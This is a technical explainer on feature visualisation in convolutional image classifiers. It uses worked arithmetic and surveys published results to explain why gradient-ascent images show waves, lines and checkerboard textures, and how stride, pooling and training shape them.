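# Feature visualisation by gradient ascent in image networks: what wave, line and high-frequency patterns show about a filter

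## How gradient ascent makes an image for a filter

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, is a method for studying image networks, which are programs that have learned from examples to do something with a picture, usually to name the object it shows. A researcher picks one part of a network, starts with an image of random noise, and changes the pixels a little at a time so that the part responds more and more strongly. The result is an optimised image. If the part detects eyes, the researcher hopes that eyes will appear in the image.

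Optimised images sometimes resemble objects, but they are also full of ripples, parallel lines and very fine speckle, which have no obvious connection to any object. These patterns may reflect what the network learned from its training pictures, or they may be a by-product of the network's design or of the procedure that changed the pixels. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how a network turns pixels into a response, and of how the procedure works back from the response to the pixels.

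### The parts of a convolutional network

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel for brightness, or three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers, most of which consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of learned weights, often three by three. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. Lecture notes from the University of Pisa give the formula for a three-by-three filter as a = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + w9x9 + b, with the same nine weights at every position. For a colour image, the filter has one such grid for each of the three colours.

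MIT's *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), a chapter of course notes, applies the two-weight filter (−1, +1) to a single row of pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0. The responses are 0 0 1 0 0 −1 1 −1 0 0. If 1 is a bright pixel and 0 a dark one, the filter detects edges, giving +1 where dark turns to bright, −1 where bright turns to dark, and 0 where nothing changes. The filter (−1, +1, −1) responds positively at only one place in the same row, the bright pixel with a dark pixel on each side.

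A channel is the map of one filter's responses across all positions. A layer with 64 filters turns one image into 64 channels, and the next layer takes those channels as its input. Below, a unit means a single channel, or a single output such as a class score, that we want to explain.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows the filter, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. In the MIT example it would leave 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0, so the channel marks only the dark-to-bright edges. Without a step like this, a stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum.

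Stride is the number of pixels a filter moves between one application and the next. A stride of two keeps only every other response in the row, which leaves 0 1 0 1 0. If the original row is shifted one pixel to the right, the two edges fall between the positions where the filter lands, and the result is 0 0 0 0 0. Pooling, which merges neighbouring responses into one, is less sensitive to such shifts. Taking the maximum of each pair of responses instead gives 0 1 0 1 0 both before and after the shift. Slides from the University of Waterloo list the maximum, the average and a norm as the usual ways to pool, and note that pooling treats each channel separately and has no weights to learn.

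The receptive field of a response is the region of the input image that can affect it. For a three-by-three filter in the first layer, the receptive field is three by three pixels. A three-by-three filter in the second layer covers nine first-layer responses, which together depend on five by five pixels, or seven by seven if the first layer has a stride of two. Filters in later layers can therefore respond to larger patterns.

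### Gratings and spatial frequency

A grating is an image of parallel stripes whose brightness follows a single sine wave. Its spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel, or per image. Stanford University's *Fourier Transform* tutorial describes low frequencies as slow changes in brightness across the image, and high frequencies are rapid changes.

Every image is a sum of gratings of different frequencies, directions, strengths and offsets. The calculation that finds the strengths is the Fourier transform, which Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe as simply a change of basis: the same image, written in other numbers. Four pixels make the point. The row (1, 0, 0, 0), a single bright dot, equals

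0.25 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0, −1, 0) + 0.25 × (1, −1, 1, −1).

The three terms are a flat grey, a wave that repeats every four pixels and a wave that repeats every two pixels. A small, sharp detail therefore contains all the frequencies, unlike a pure wave, which contains only one.

The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) is also the finest stripe that a pixel grid can hold. Its period is two pixels, one light and one dark, which is 0.5 cycles per pixel, or 90 cycles across an image 180 pixels wide. Any finer wave looks like a coarser one when sampled at whole pixels. For example, a wave of 0.75 cycles per pixel has the same values there as a wave of 0.25. A checkerboard of single pixels alternates at the limit both horizontally and vertically.

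A Gabor pattern is a grating that fades towards its edges, so only a few stripes are visible. Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues (2020) report in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* that the first layer of every vision model they had looked at consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors.

### The loop

The image x is a list of pixel values, and the activation a(x) is the number that the researcher wants to raise.

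1. Fill x with random noise.
2. Run the network on x and compute a(x).
3. Compute the gradient ∇a(x). It has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which a rises as that value rises.
4. Replace x with x + η∇a(x), where the step size η is a small number.
5. Clip any pixel value that has left the permitted range.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when a is high enough or after a fixed number of rounds.

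*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the method, points out that gradient ascent on an image is close to training. The difference is that it adjusts the image instead of the weights, which stay frozen.

Suppose the image has three pixels and the unit computes a = x1 − x3. The starting noise is x = (0.4, 0.5, 0.2), so a = 0.2. Raising x1 raises a at a rate of 1, changing x2 has no effect, and raising x3 lowers a at a rate of 1, so the gradient is (1, 0, −1). With a step size of η = 0.1, the first step changes the image to (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) and raises a to 0.4. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, a stops rising after six steps, when the image is (1, 0.5, 0) and a = 1. The first pixel is now white and the third is black. The middle pixel still has its starting noise value because a does not depend on it.

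If a ReLU follows the sum, a is x1 − x3 or zero, whichever is larger. At a starting image of (0.2, 0.5, 0.4), the sum is −0.2 and the activation is 0. Raising x1 by 0.01 changes the sum to −0.19, but the activation is still 0. The same holds for any small change to any pixel, so every entry of the gradient is zero and the loop never changes the image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, maximised the total input to a unit, before its non-linear step. In the example, this restores the gradient (1, 0, −1). Averaging over a whole channel usually helps too, because some positions are likely to start above zero when the input is noise.

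In a deep network, the gradient travels back through many layers to reach the image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the rule for each kind of layer. A convolutional layer passes the gradient back by convolving it with the same filter, flipped. A ReLU layer passes the gradient back where the layer's input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. Max pooling sends all of the gradient to the position that held the maximum. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends on the ReLU and pooling layers as well as the learned weights.

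Programs differ in ways that affect the image. *Visualizing what convnets learn* (fchollet, 2020) starts from nearly uniform grey and maximises the mean of one channel of the classifier ResNet50V2, leaving out positions near the border. It rescales the gradient to a fixed length at each of 30 steps, then sets the contrast of the finished image to a standard value. The strength of the stripes on the screen therefore carries no information about the filter. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a 2021 course project, starts from full-strength noise, clips after every step and stops after ten. It describes its image for one channel of another classifier, VGG19, as not identical to the one in OpenAI Microscope, an online collection, but clearly the same feature. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses 2,560 steps for most of its images, with several additions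 that reduce noise.

### What to maximise

So far a(x) has stood for any quantity the researcher wants to increase. *Feature Visualization* compares five choices of a(x). In the table, a neuron is one filter at one position, and the softmax is a classifier's last step, which turns raw class scores into probabilities.

| Objective | Number to maximise | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One filter's response at one position | The pattern, once, inside that receptive field |
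| Channel | One filter's responses over all positions | The pattern wherever it fits, usually many times |
| Layer | The squares of all responses in a layer | More of whatever the layer already responds to |
| Class score | A class's output before the softmax | Evidence for the class |
| Class probability | The same output after the softmax | Evidence for the class, or less evidence for the others |

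A channel objective rewards the filter's activation at every position at once, so the optimised image tends to repeat its pattern from edge to edge. This repetition is not evidence that the filter prefers a repeating input. Optimising for a single neuron changes only the pixels in its receptive field, and the resulting image gives a better idea of how many stripes the neuron responds to.

The layer objective creates a feedback loop in which responses that are already strong grow fastest, because the gradient of a squared response is twice the response times the gradient of the response.

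Researchers disagree about whether to maximise a class's raw score or its softmax probability. The softmax computes the probability of class c as exp(Sc) divided by the sum of exp(Sk) over all classes k, where S is the raw score. If there are two classes and each scores 1, both have a probability of 0.5. Raising the first score to 3 lifts the first probability to 0.88. Lowering the second score to −1 has the same effect, so the image need not show anything of the first class. Simonyan and colleagues chose the raw score for this reason. They also tried the probability and found the images less clear. *Feature Visualization* reports the same experience but leaves open another explanation, that the softmax simply makes gradient ascent harder. Nguyen and colleagues defend the softmax because maximising the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" output too, perhaps even more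 strongly, since the two antelopes look alike. The image may then miss what distinguishes a hartebeest. Which objective is better depends on whether one wants to know what drives a class score or what sets the class apart from similar classes.

### Where the method came from

The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges in a particular orientation. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent instead of searching through test images, and named the method activation maximisation. They used small, non-convolutional networks, with images of handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) and patches of natural scenes (12 × 12). Nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern, but on 20 × 20 patches they led to more than one. In 2013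 Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional classifier with 1,000 classes, trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet. They started from a blank image and added a penalty on large pixel values. In June 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka brought the method to the public with *Inceptionism* (2015), in which they amplified whatever a chosen layer already detected in a photograph, so that birds appeared in clouds. They released the code two weeks later as *DeepDream*. *Inceptionism* also reported that starting from noise and optimising for "banana" does not work very well unless neighbouring pixels are also required to resemble each other, as they do in natural images.

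### What the images look like

Much of the later work concerns InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues sorted the 1,056 units of its first five layers into families, using optimised images, the photographs that excite each unit most, and the weights between layers.

The first layer, conv2d0, shows Gabor patterns and colour contrasts, somewhat messier than in other networks. Its Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs that are negatives of each other. In the next layer, conv2d1, some units combine both filters in a pair and respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark, and largely regardless of its exact position. In conv2d2, about a quarter of the units respond to a single longer line. Tiny curves, corners and the first textures, including hatching and high-frequency patterns, also appear in this layer. The optimised images of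 the curves are visibly made of short Gabor segments. The layer mixed3a adds larger curves, small circles and triangles. By mixed3b, spirals, parting fur, object boundaries and crude heads appear.

Units in later layers mostly respond to objects. *Feature Visualization* shows a unit in mixed5a that responds to several kinds of ball. Some late units respond to things that don't belong to a single category, such as one in mixed4e that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies.

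These families are a working classification from 2020, presented as ad hoc. Some units were studied thoroughly, but many were studied for only a few minutes. Gorton (2024) re-examined the same five layers with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of candidate features, up to eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. If single units mix several features, an optimised image of one unit may mix them too.

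Three motifs recur in these pictures, and spatial frequency gives a way to keep them apart.

Waves are smooth, parallel light and dark bands that cover much of the image. Most of their strength is near one frequency and one direction, as in a grating, although the bands may bend.

Lines are narrow and sharp, have a clear direction, and appear alone or in parallel. A cut across a thin line looks like the single bright dot in the four-pixel example, so a line has one direction but a wide spread of frequencies. There is no natural boundary between a dense set of parallel lines and a wave.

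Fine high-frequency texture is a speckle, mesh or checkerboard pattern with a frequency close to the limit of 0.5 cycles per pixel. A viewer may need to enlarge the image to see it. This texture dominates when gradient ascent runs without constraints. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a classifier labels "bell pepper" but in which a person sees only noise.

### Three possible sources

A motif can appear in the image because the unit learned to respond to something like it in the training pictures. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in mixed3a of InceptionV1 that seem to respond where fine detail on one side of the receptive field meets coarse, slowly varying brightness on the other. For these units, fine texture on half of the image fairly represents what they detect. A learned motif should change when the training changes, and it should also appear in the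 natural images that activate the unit.

The network's architecture is another possible cause of these patterns. Strides and pooling treat pixels unequally, whatever the weights are, and *Feature Visualization* shows that each such step creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The 2017 paper considers this an important part of the explanation for high-frequency patterns, but says the rest is not fully understood. If this is right, the same texture should appear for units that detect quite different things, and should shift when the stride changes. Strides and pooling cannot fully explain waves, however, because Erhan and colleagues found gratings in the second layer of a network that had neither. They had trained it on whitened patches, in which fine detail is stronger than in ordinary photographs, so the training data may have contributed.

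Finally, the optimiser can shape the image through the starting noise, the step size, the number of steps, and any regulariser (a constraint that keeps the image reasonable by some standard). In the three-pixel example, the middle pixel stayed at 0.5 only because the loop happened to start there. A motif that comes from the optimiser should change when the researcher changes the loop but not the network.

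A single image can combine patterns with different causes. For example, a unit may really respond to fine diagonal stripes, while a stride of two adds a grid and the channel objective repeats both patterns across the image.

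## What the mathematics predicts: why a wave is often the strongest input

If gradient ascent produces waves even for a filter with random weights, which has learned nothing, then a wave in an optimised image is weak evidence of learning. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) proved that this happens for one simple kind of unit. They were trying to explain why random filters did almost as well as trained ones in object recognition. In 2009 Jarrett and colleagues had found that a one-layer convolutional network with random filters reached 53% accuracy on Caltech101, a standard recognition test, and that training the filters raised this only to 54.2%. Jarrett's group had also computed the strongest inputs numerically and found that they were often sinusoidal.

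### One filter, squared and summed

The unit that Saxe and colleagues analysed applies one filter at every position of an n × n image, then pools the responses by summing their squares. Doubling the contrast of an image quadruples this sum, so comparisons are only meaningful between images of equal overall strength. The proof therefore fixes the norm of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) at one. Pixel values can be negative, with zero as mid-grey. The filter wraps around, so when it runs off the right edge of the image it continues at the left.

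Under these conditions, according to Theorem 2.1, the strongest input is a single grating:

x[m, s] = (√2/n) cos(2πmv/n + 2πsh/n + φ).

Here m and s are the row and column of the pixel, and v and h are the numbers of cycles down and across the image. The pair (v, h) is the frequency at which the filter is strongest, found by padding the filter with zeros to the size of the image and taking the Fourier transform. The phase φ, which sets where the light bands fall, is arbitrary. The only condition on the filter is that its strongest frequency is not zero. If it is zero, the best input is a uniform image.

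The proof rests on two properties of the Fourier transform. First, it turns convolution into multiplication. If the image contains a grating of frequency k with strength Xk, the responses contain the same grating with strength FkXk, where Fk depends only on the filter. Second, with suitable scaling, the transform leaves the sum of squares unchanged. The activation is therefore

a(x) = Σ |Fk|² |Xk|², where Σ |Xk|² = 1.

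This is a weighted average of the numbers |Fk|², the filter's squared spectrum. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and reaches it only if all the weight is on that number. The best image therefore puts all its strength into the filter's strongest frequency. Its phase does not matter, because the formula uses only the size of Xk. If two frequencies tie for the maximum, any mixture of them does equally well.

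### An example with eight pixels

On a row of eight pixels that wraps around, the edge filter (1, 0, −1) has the response x(i) − x(i+2) at pixel i. The filter's squared spectrum at k cycles across the row is 2 − 2cos(πk/2). For comparison, the arbitrarily chosen filter (2, −1, 1) has the squared spectrum 6 − 6cos(πk/4) + 4cos(πk/2).

| Cycles across the row (k) | Period in pixels | Edge filter (1, 0, −1) | Arbitrary filter (2, −1, 1) |
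|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | uniform | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 16 |

The edge filter's spectrum peaks at k = 2, a period of four pixels. The row ½ × (1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0) has this period and norm one. The filter's responses to it are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, and their squares add up to 4. A row of two broad bands, (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)/√8, also has norm one, but the filter responds only near its two edges, one in the middle and one where the ends of the row meet, and the sum of squares is 2. The striped row gets a higher sum because it fits more edges into the same length.

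For the filter (2, −1, 1), the row with the highest sum of squared responses is (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1)/√8, a wave of period two, which scores 16. A copy of the filter, (2, −1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)/√6, scores only 10.3, although it produces the largest single response, 2.45 where it lines up with the filter. The wave's responses are only 1.41 in size, but they occur at all eight positions. Maximising a first-layer filter's response at one position therefore produces a copy of the filter, while maximising the sum of squares produces a wave.

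The wave also leaves out most of what distinguishes one filter from another. The filters (1, −1) and (2, −1, 1) both respond most strongly at period two, so their best images are identical. Only the wave's frequency and, in two dimensions, its direction carry information about the weights.

Fine texture can arise in the same way. In two dimensions, a filter with 4 at the centre and −1 at each of the four nearest neighbours detects a bright dot on a darker background. It responds most strongly to the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent in both directions, so its best image is a checkerboard of single pixels. The checkerboard appears even with a stride of one, without the uneven pixel coverage that causes checkerboard patterns in real networks.

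### How the loop finds the wave

Gradient ascent does not always find the best possible image, but it does for this unit. The formula for a(x) implies that one step of size η multiplies the strength of each frequency by 1 + 2η|Fk|². For the edge filter with η = 0.1, the factor is 1.8 for the wave of period four, 1.4 for the frequencies on either side, and 1 for uniform brightness and the finest stripe. After ten steps, the wave of period four has grown 357-fold and its neighbours only 29-fold. Random noise contains all frequencies in roughly equal amounts, so the wave of period four soon dominates. The position of its stripes depends on the position of that wave in the starting noise.

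On a larger image the frequencies lie closer together, and the strongest one takes much longer to dominate. In a row of 224 pixels, the squared spectrum of the edge filter is 4 at its peak and 3.997 at the next frequency. Even after 2,560 steps of the same size, the strongest wave has grown only about 2.5 times as much as its neighbour. Nearly equal frequencies add up to a wave that swells and fades across the image. In two dimensions the bands can also bend and fork, which may be why optimised images rarely show a perfect grating.

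### Images that do not wrap around

Most networks do not wrap images around at the edges. Theorem 2.2 covers filters applied only where they fit entirely inside the image. In that case, some grating scores within K/n of the best norm-one image, where K = 4k³‖f‖², k is the width of the filter and ‖f‖² is the sum of its squared weights.

The proof compares convolution with and without wrap-around. Both give the same responses in the interior, but wrap-around adds fewer than 2kn responses at the edge. Removing those responses can only lower an image's score, so no image can score more without wrap-around than the best grating scores with it. The grating loses little when they are removed, because its strength is spread over the whole image. No pixel exceeds √2/n in magnitude, and each edge response involves k² pixels, so its square is at most 2k²‖f‖²/n². Multiplying this by 2kn bounds the grating's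 total loss.

The bound is useful only for small filters on large images. With wrap-around, the best score lies between ‖f‖² and k²‖f‖². For a 3 × 3 filter on an image 224 pixels wide, K/n is about 0.48‖f‖², so the guarantee is meaningful. Saxe and colleagues illustrate their theorems with random 6 × 6 filters and 20 × 20 inputs. For those sizes, K/n is 43‖f‖², which exceeds the maximum possible score of 36‖f‖², so the theorem guarantees nothing and one has to compute the best input directly.

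In an eight-pixel row without wrap-around, the edge filter's best input is (0.27, 0, −0.65, 0, 0.65, 0, −0.27, 0), which scores 3.41, while the plain grating scores 3. The best input still has a period of four pixels, but it fades towards the ends, like a Gabor pattern. In a row of 80 pixels, the grating comes closer to the best score, reaching 3.90 out of a possible 3.99. A pooling unit that covers a small region can therefore yield something close to a Gabor pattern even if its filter looks nothing like one. Saxe and colleagues made the same point about random weights, and concluded that convolutional square pooling does not need Gabor filters to be selective for frequency.

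### From sums of squares to the channel objective

The layer objective in *DeepDream* is the sum of squared responses. In a first layer with several filters and a greyscale input, the filters' squared spectra add up, and the best image is again a single wave. The channel objective adds up one filter's responses without squaring them, and Saxe and colleagues do not treat it. The derivation below is this report's own and uses only the definitions.

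Suppose first that no ReLU follows the filter. As the filter moves round the row, each weight multiplies each pixel exactly once, so the total response is the sum of the weights times the sum of the pixels. Only the mean brightness of the image affects this total. If the weights add up to zero, as they do for (1, 0, −1), the total is zero for every image and gradient ascent has no gradient to follow.

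A ReLU changes this because it keeps only the positive part of each response, which equals half the response plus half its absolute value. If the weights add up to zero, the responses before the ReLU also add up to zero over the whole row, so the sum after the ReLU is half the sum of their absolute values. The table gives the results for the edge filter, with every row scaled to norm one.

| Row, before scaling | Sum of squares | Channel objective after the ReLU |
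|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |

Stripes again score highest, at 2.83, which is the maximum possible. For a given sum of squares, the sum of absolute values is largest when all the responses have the same size, as they do in the first row. The first two rows are the same wave at different phases, so phase now has some effect on the score. For any filter whose weights add up to zero, a smooth wave at the filter's strongest frequency reaches about 90% of the theoretical ceiling on a large image with many pixels per cycle. Sharper-edged stripes may score slightly higher.

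Most programs limit the range of each pixel rather than the norm, but the result for the edge filter is the same. With pixels between 0 and 1, no response can exceed 1 in size. Only the row (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and its shifted copies reach that limit at every position.

If a filter's weights do not sum to zero, the average brightness of the input also affects its response. For the filter (2, −1, 1), a uniform row of norm one and the wave of period two both score 5.66 on the channel objective. A combination of the two, (3, −1, 3, −1, 3, −1, 3, −1)/√40, keeps the stripes but is brighter on average than the wave, and it scores 6.32.

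### Stacks of layers

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, used singular vectors to extend the Fourier argument from one filter to a stack of layers. The first right singular vector of a linear map is the norm-one input that the map stretches most. Each later one is the norm-one input that it stretches most among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

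For any number of convolutional layers with a stride of one, wrap-around and no ReLU, the singular vectors can all be single Fourier waves. Each has one frequency, one direction and a strength for each input channel. In a photograph, these strengths set the wave's colour. The singular vectors can take this form because every layer multiplies each wave by a factor (with several channels, by a small matrix) and never turns one frequency into another, so the whole stack does the same. Tsuzuku and Sato show that the result still holds with normalisation layers, which rescale each channel, and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

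A stride greater than one mixes frequencies. When the network keeps only every second response, waves that agree at those positions become indistinguishable. Each singular vector can then combine these matching frequencies, up to four in two dimensions for a stride of two. In the eight-pixel row, with the filter (2, −1, 1), a stride of two and the sum of squares as objective, the pure wave of period two scores 8, while the row (3, −1, 3, −1, 3, −1, 3, −1)/√40 scores 10. The higher-scoring row adds uniform brightness to a wave of period two, and these two frequencies match at every second pixel. On a real image, a stride of two can pair a slow wave with a fine ripple close to the pixel limit. Average pooling is a special case of a strided convolution and has the same effect.

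Real classifiers contain ReLUs, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested whether single waves still have an unusually strong effect. They added one faint wave to many photographs and counted how often the network's answer changed. On ImageNet photographs, where each pixel could change by at most 10/255 of the brightness range, one fixed wave changed 34.6% of the answers from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1, with added normalisation layers). Random noise with the same limit changed 8.2%. For VGG16, another classifier, the figures were 49.7% and 11.5%. On smaller datasets, altering single pixels by the full brightness range changed almost no answers.

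In most cases, a fully connected network, which has no convolutions, lacked this marked sensitivity to particular waves. This is evidence that the sensitivity comes from the architecture. The theory cannot explain the gratings that Erhan and colleagues found in 2009, because their network was not convolutional either. Those gratings must have come from the network's learned weights.

Tsuzuku and Sato measured changes in a class label, not the activation of a chosen unit, so a wave that disrupts many classifications need not be the strongest input for any one channel. Their results still make it plausible that the frequency structure of the linear theory partly carries over to deep networks with ReLUs.

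### Which frequencies training produces

If almost any filter produces a wave, the effect of training must lie in the wave's frequency. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) measured how strongly the first-layer filters of several networks respond to different frequencies. They took small patches from the training images and computed their principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation between patches. For natural images, each component is close to a single spatial frequency. To measure a layer's energy at one component, they multiplied each filter by the component, weight by weight, and summed the products for that filter. They then took the root mean square of these sums over all filters.

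Random filters have nearly the same energy at all frequencies. In trained networks, the energy peaks at intermediate frequencies and is low at the lowest and highest frequencies. When VGG11 was trained from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting energy profiles correlated at 0.99 with each other and at about −0.13 with the untrained profile. The profiles of VGG11 and ResNet18, which has a different design, correlated at 0.87.

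The layer objective sums squared responses over all filters, so it depends on much the same quantity. Maximising the first layer of a trained network should therefore produce waves of intermediate frequency. For an untrained network, the resulting frequency depends on chance differences between the random weights. The profile is an average over the layer, so a single filter may respond most strongly to a different frequency.

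Chowers and Weiss found evidence that the intermediate peak does not reflect what is useful for recognising objects. When they trained networks on randomly assigned labels, so that there was nothing to recognise, the profiles still had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the normal ones. When they froze the first layer at its random weights, deep networks classified about as well as they did with a trained first layer, evidently because later layers compensated.

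They explain the profile with a formula for a network with one convolutional layer and no ReLU. If λ is the strength of a component in the training patches, η the step size of training and t the number of steps, the filters' energy at that component is proportional to

(1 − (1 − ηλ²)^t) / λ.

With a step size of 0.5, filters after one step respond a tenth as strongly to a component with λ = 0.1 as to one with λ = 1. The two responses are equal after about 21 steps, and in the limit the response to the weaker component is ten times as strong. In photographs, low frequencies are the strong components, so the peak moves from low to high frequencies during training. If training stops partway, the peak is at middle frequencies. The formula's correlation with the profiles of real networks was between 0.90 and 0.96, although Chowers and Weiss chose t to fit each profile, which makes agreement easier.

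In a linear network one can also ask about the final output. The whole network then reduces to one weight per pixel, and the norm-one image with the highest class score is simply this set of weights, rescaled. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied which weights training produces when many solutions fit the data equally well. They considered filters as wide as the image and two classes that a linear rule can separate. For a network with L layers, training tends towards a solution that keeps the following quantity small, where βk is the strength of the weights at frequency k:

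(Σ |βk|^(2/L))^(L/2).

A solution with one frequency of strength 1 has the same sum of squares as a solution with four frequencies of strength ½. With two layers, the penalty is 1 for the first solution and 2 for the second. With four layers, it is 1 for the first and 8 for the second. Deeper convolutional networks thus favour solutions with few frequencies, and their best images consist of few waves. Fully connected linear networks have no such preference at any depth. The proof assumes that training converges, and it shows only that the solution is a stationary point of the penalty, which need not be the minimum.

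This result does not determine which few frequencies survive. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) found in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* that training with weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, favours the frequencies that are common in the training images. In the simplest case, a single layer, the penalty multiplies the weight at each frequency by τ/(λ + τ), where τ is the variance of the training images at that frequency and λ is now the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, a frequency with variance 9 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with variance 1/9 keeps 10%. Natural images vary most at low frequencies, so the theory predicts that networks trained on them will be most sensitive to those frequencies.

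Godfrey and colleagues tested this on networks with ReLUs. They trained some on ordinary photographs and others on photographs with the low frequencies removed, then measured how quickly the output changed along each wave. The sensitivity broadly followed the training images, and did so more closely with stronger weight decay and, in networks with image-sized filters, with greater depth. However, networks trained without low frequencies remained sensitive to the very lowest ones, and the predictions could fail for networks with skip connections or a different training objective.

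All of this theory assumes filters as wide as the image, whereas real filters are often three pixels wide. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, argue that narrow filters shift the learned weights towards high frequencies. They attribute this to the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, by which a pattern confined to a few pixels cannot be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. But that principle alone implies a spread towards both low and high frequencies. For example, the narrow filter (1, 2, 1) still responds most strongly to uniform brightness. Their proof sketch for linear networks also relies on an inequality for total energy, which does not determine how the energy divides between high and low frequencies.

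In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (2024), Caro, Ju and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide. The wider the filters, the smaller the share of high-frequency energy in the learned weights. The researchers also hid a high-frequency signal in each image that revealed its correct class. A three-layer linear network with narrow filters used this signal to raise its accuracy from 42.5% to 98.5%, while one with image-sized filters improved only from 40.1% to 41.0%. A network with narrow filters but separate weights at every position reached only 54.7%, so the full effect requires both narrow filters and weight sharing.

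These findings point to low, intermediate and high frequencies in turn, largely because the researchers measured different things. Chowers and Weiss looked at first-layer filters, while Godfrey and colleagues looked at the output of the whole network. Caro and colleagues claim only that convolutional networks with narrow filters use higher frequencies than other designs trained on the same images. The frequency of a wave in an optimised image thus depends on the training images, the width of the filters and the length of training, so one cannot attribute it to the task alone.

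### Where the theory stops

The exact results hold for a single layer or for a network without ReLUs. A ReLU breaks the argument at its first step, because it turns one frequency into several. The edge filter's responses to a grating of period four are 1, 0, −1, 0, repeated. The ReLU changes them to 1, 0, 0, 0, repeated. This is the bright dot from the earlier four-pixel example, which is the sum of a uniform grey, a wave of period four and a wave of period two. The second layer receives three frequencies from an image that contained only one, so we can no longer treat each frequency separately.

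For very small changes to an image, a network with ReLUs still behaves like a linear map. But which ReLUs are active varies across the image, so the map is not a convolution and its singular vectors need not be waves. Max pooling has a similar effect. Tsuzuku and Sato say this is the likely reason two of their networks, LeNet and DenseNet, were less sensitive to single waves than the others.

Depth also lets a unit combine channels. Suppose one channel responds to vertical stripes and another to horizontal stripes, each with a maximum of 1, and a unit in the next layer adds the two responses, subtracts 1.5 and applies a ReLU. The unit responds only when both gratings are present, so its best image is a crossing or a corner. In InceptionV1, units that no single wave can fully activate appear as early as mixed3a. These are the high-low frequency detectors, which respond to images with two different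 halves, whereas a grating is the same everywhere.

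## Experiments that change the network: stride, pooling, training and architecture

Theory gives exact answers only for simplified networks. In a real network, a researcher can change the stride, the pooling or the training while keeping everything else fixed, then optimise the image again and see which patterns disappear.

### How a stride of two produces a checkerboard

A layer with a stride of two uses some pixels more often than others. Suppose a filter with weights (w1, w2, w3) starts at pixels 0, 2, 4 and so on along a row. Pixel 1 lies in one window, where it is multiplied by w2. Pixel 2 lies in two windows, where it is multiplied by w3 in the first and w1 in the second. If the objective is the sum of all responses, the gradient is w1 + w3 at even pixels and w2 at odd pixels. For the weights (1, 1, 1), this gives 2, 1, 2, 1 along the row. In two dimensions the row and column factors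 multiply, so the gradient forms a regular grid of 4s, 2s and 1s. With a stride of one, every pixel away from the border lies in three windows along each axis, so the grid disappears.

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) described this effect in networks that generate images. Such networks often enlarge a small image with a deconvolution, in which each point of the small image adds a square patch to the large one. Patches three pixels wide and two pixels apart overlap unevenly. Backpropagation through a strided convolution uses the same operation, so the gradient is uneven in the same way.

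A second strided layer adds a coarser grid. If two of the layers described above are stacked, the gradient along the row becomes 3, 2, 3, 1, which repeats every four pixels. Wider filters weaken the effect. The first layers of InceptionV1 and ResNet50 use 7×7 filters with a stride of two, so some pixels lie in 16 windows and others in 9.

The learned weights can cancel the grid. For example, the filter (1, 2, 1) has w1 + w3 = w2, so its gradient is 2 everywhere. According to Odena and colleagues, image generators could in theory learn such weights but rarely balance them completely, because this rules out too many useful filters. Even when the filter width was a multiple of the stride, so that the filter covered all pixels equally, the generators often learned weights that produced a milder checkerboard.

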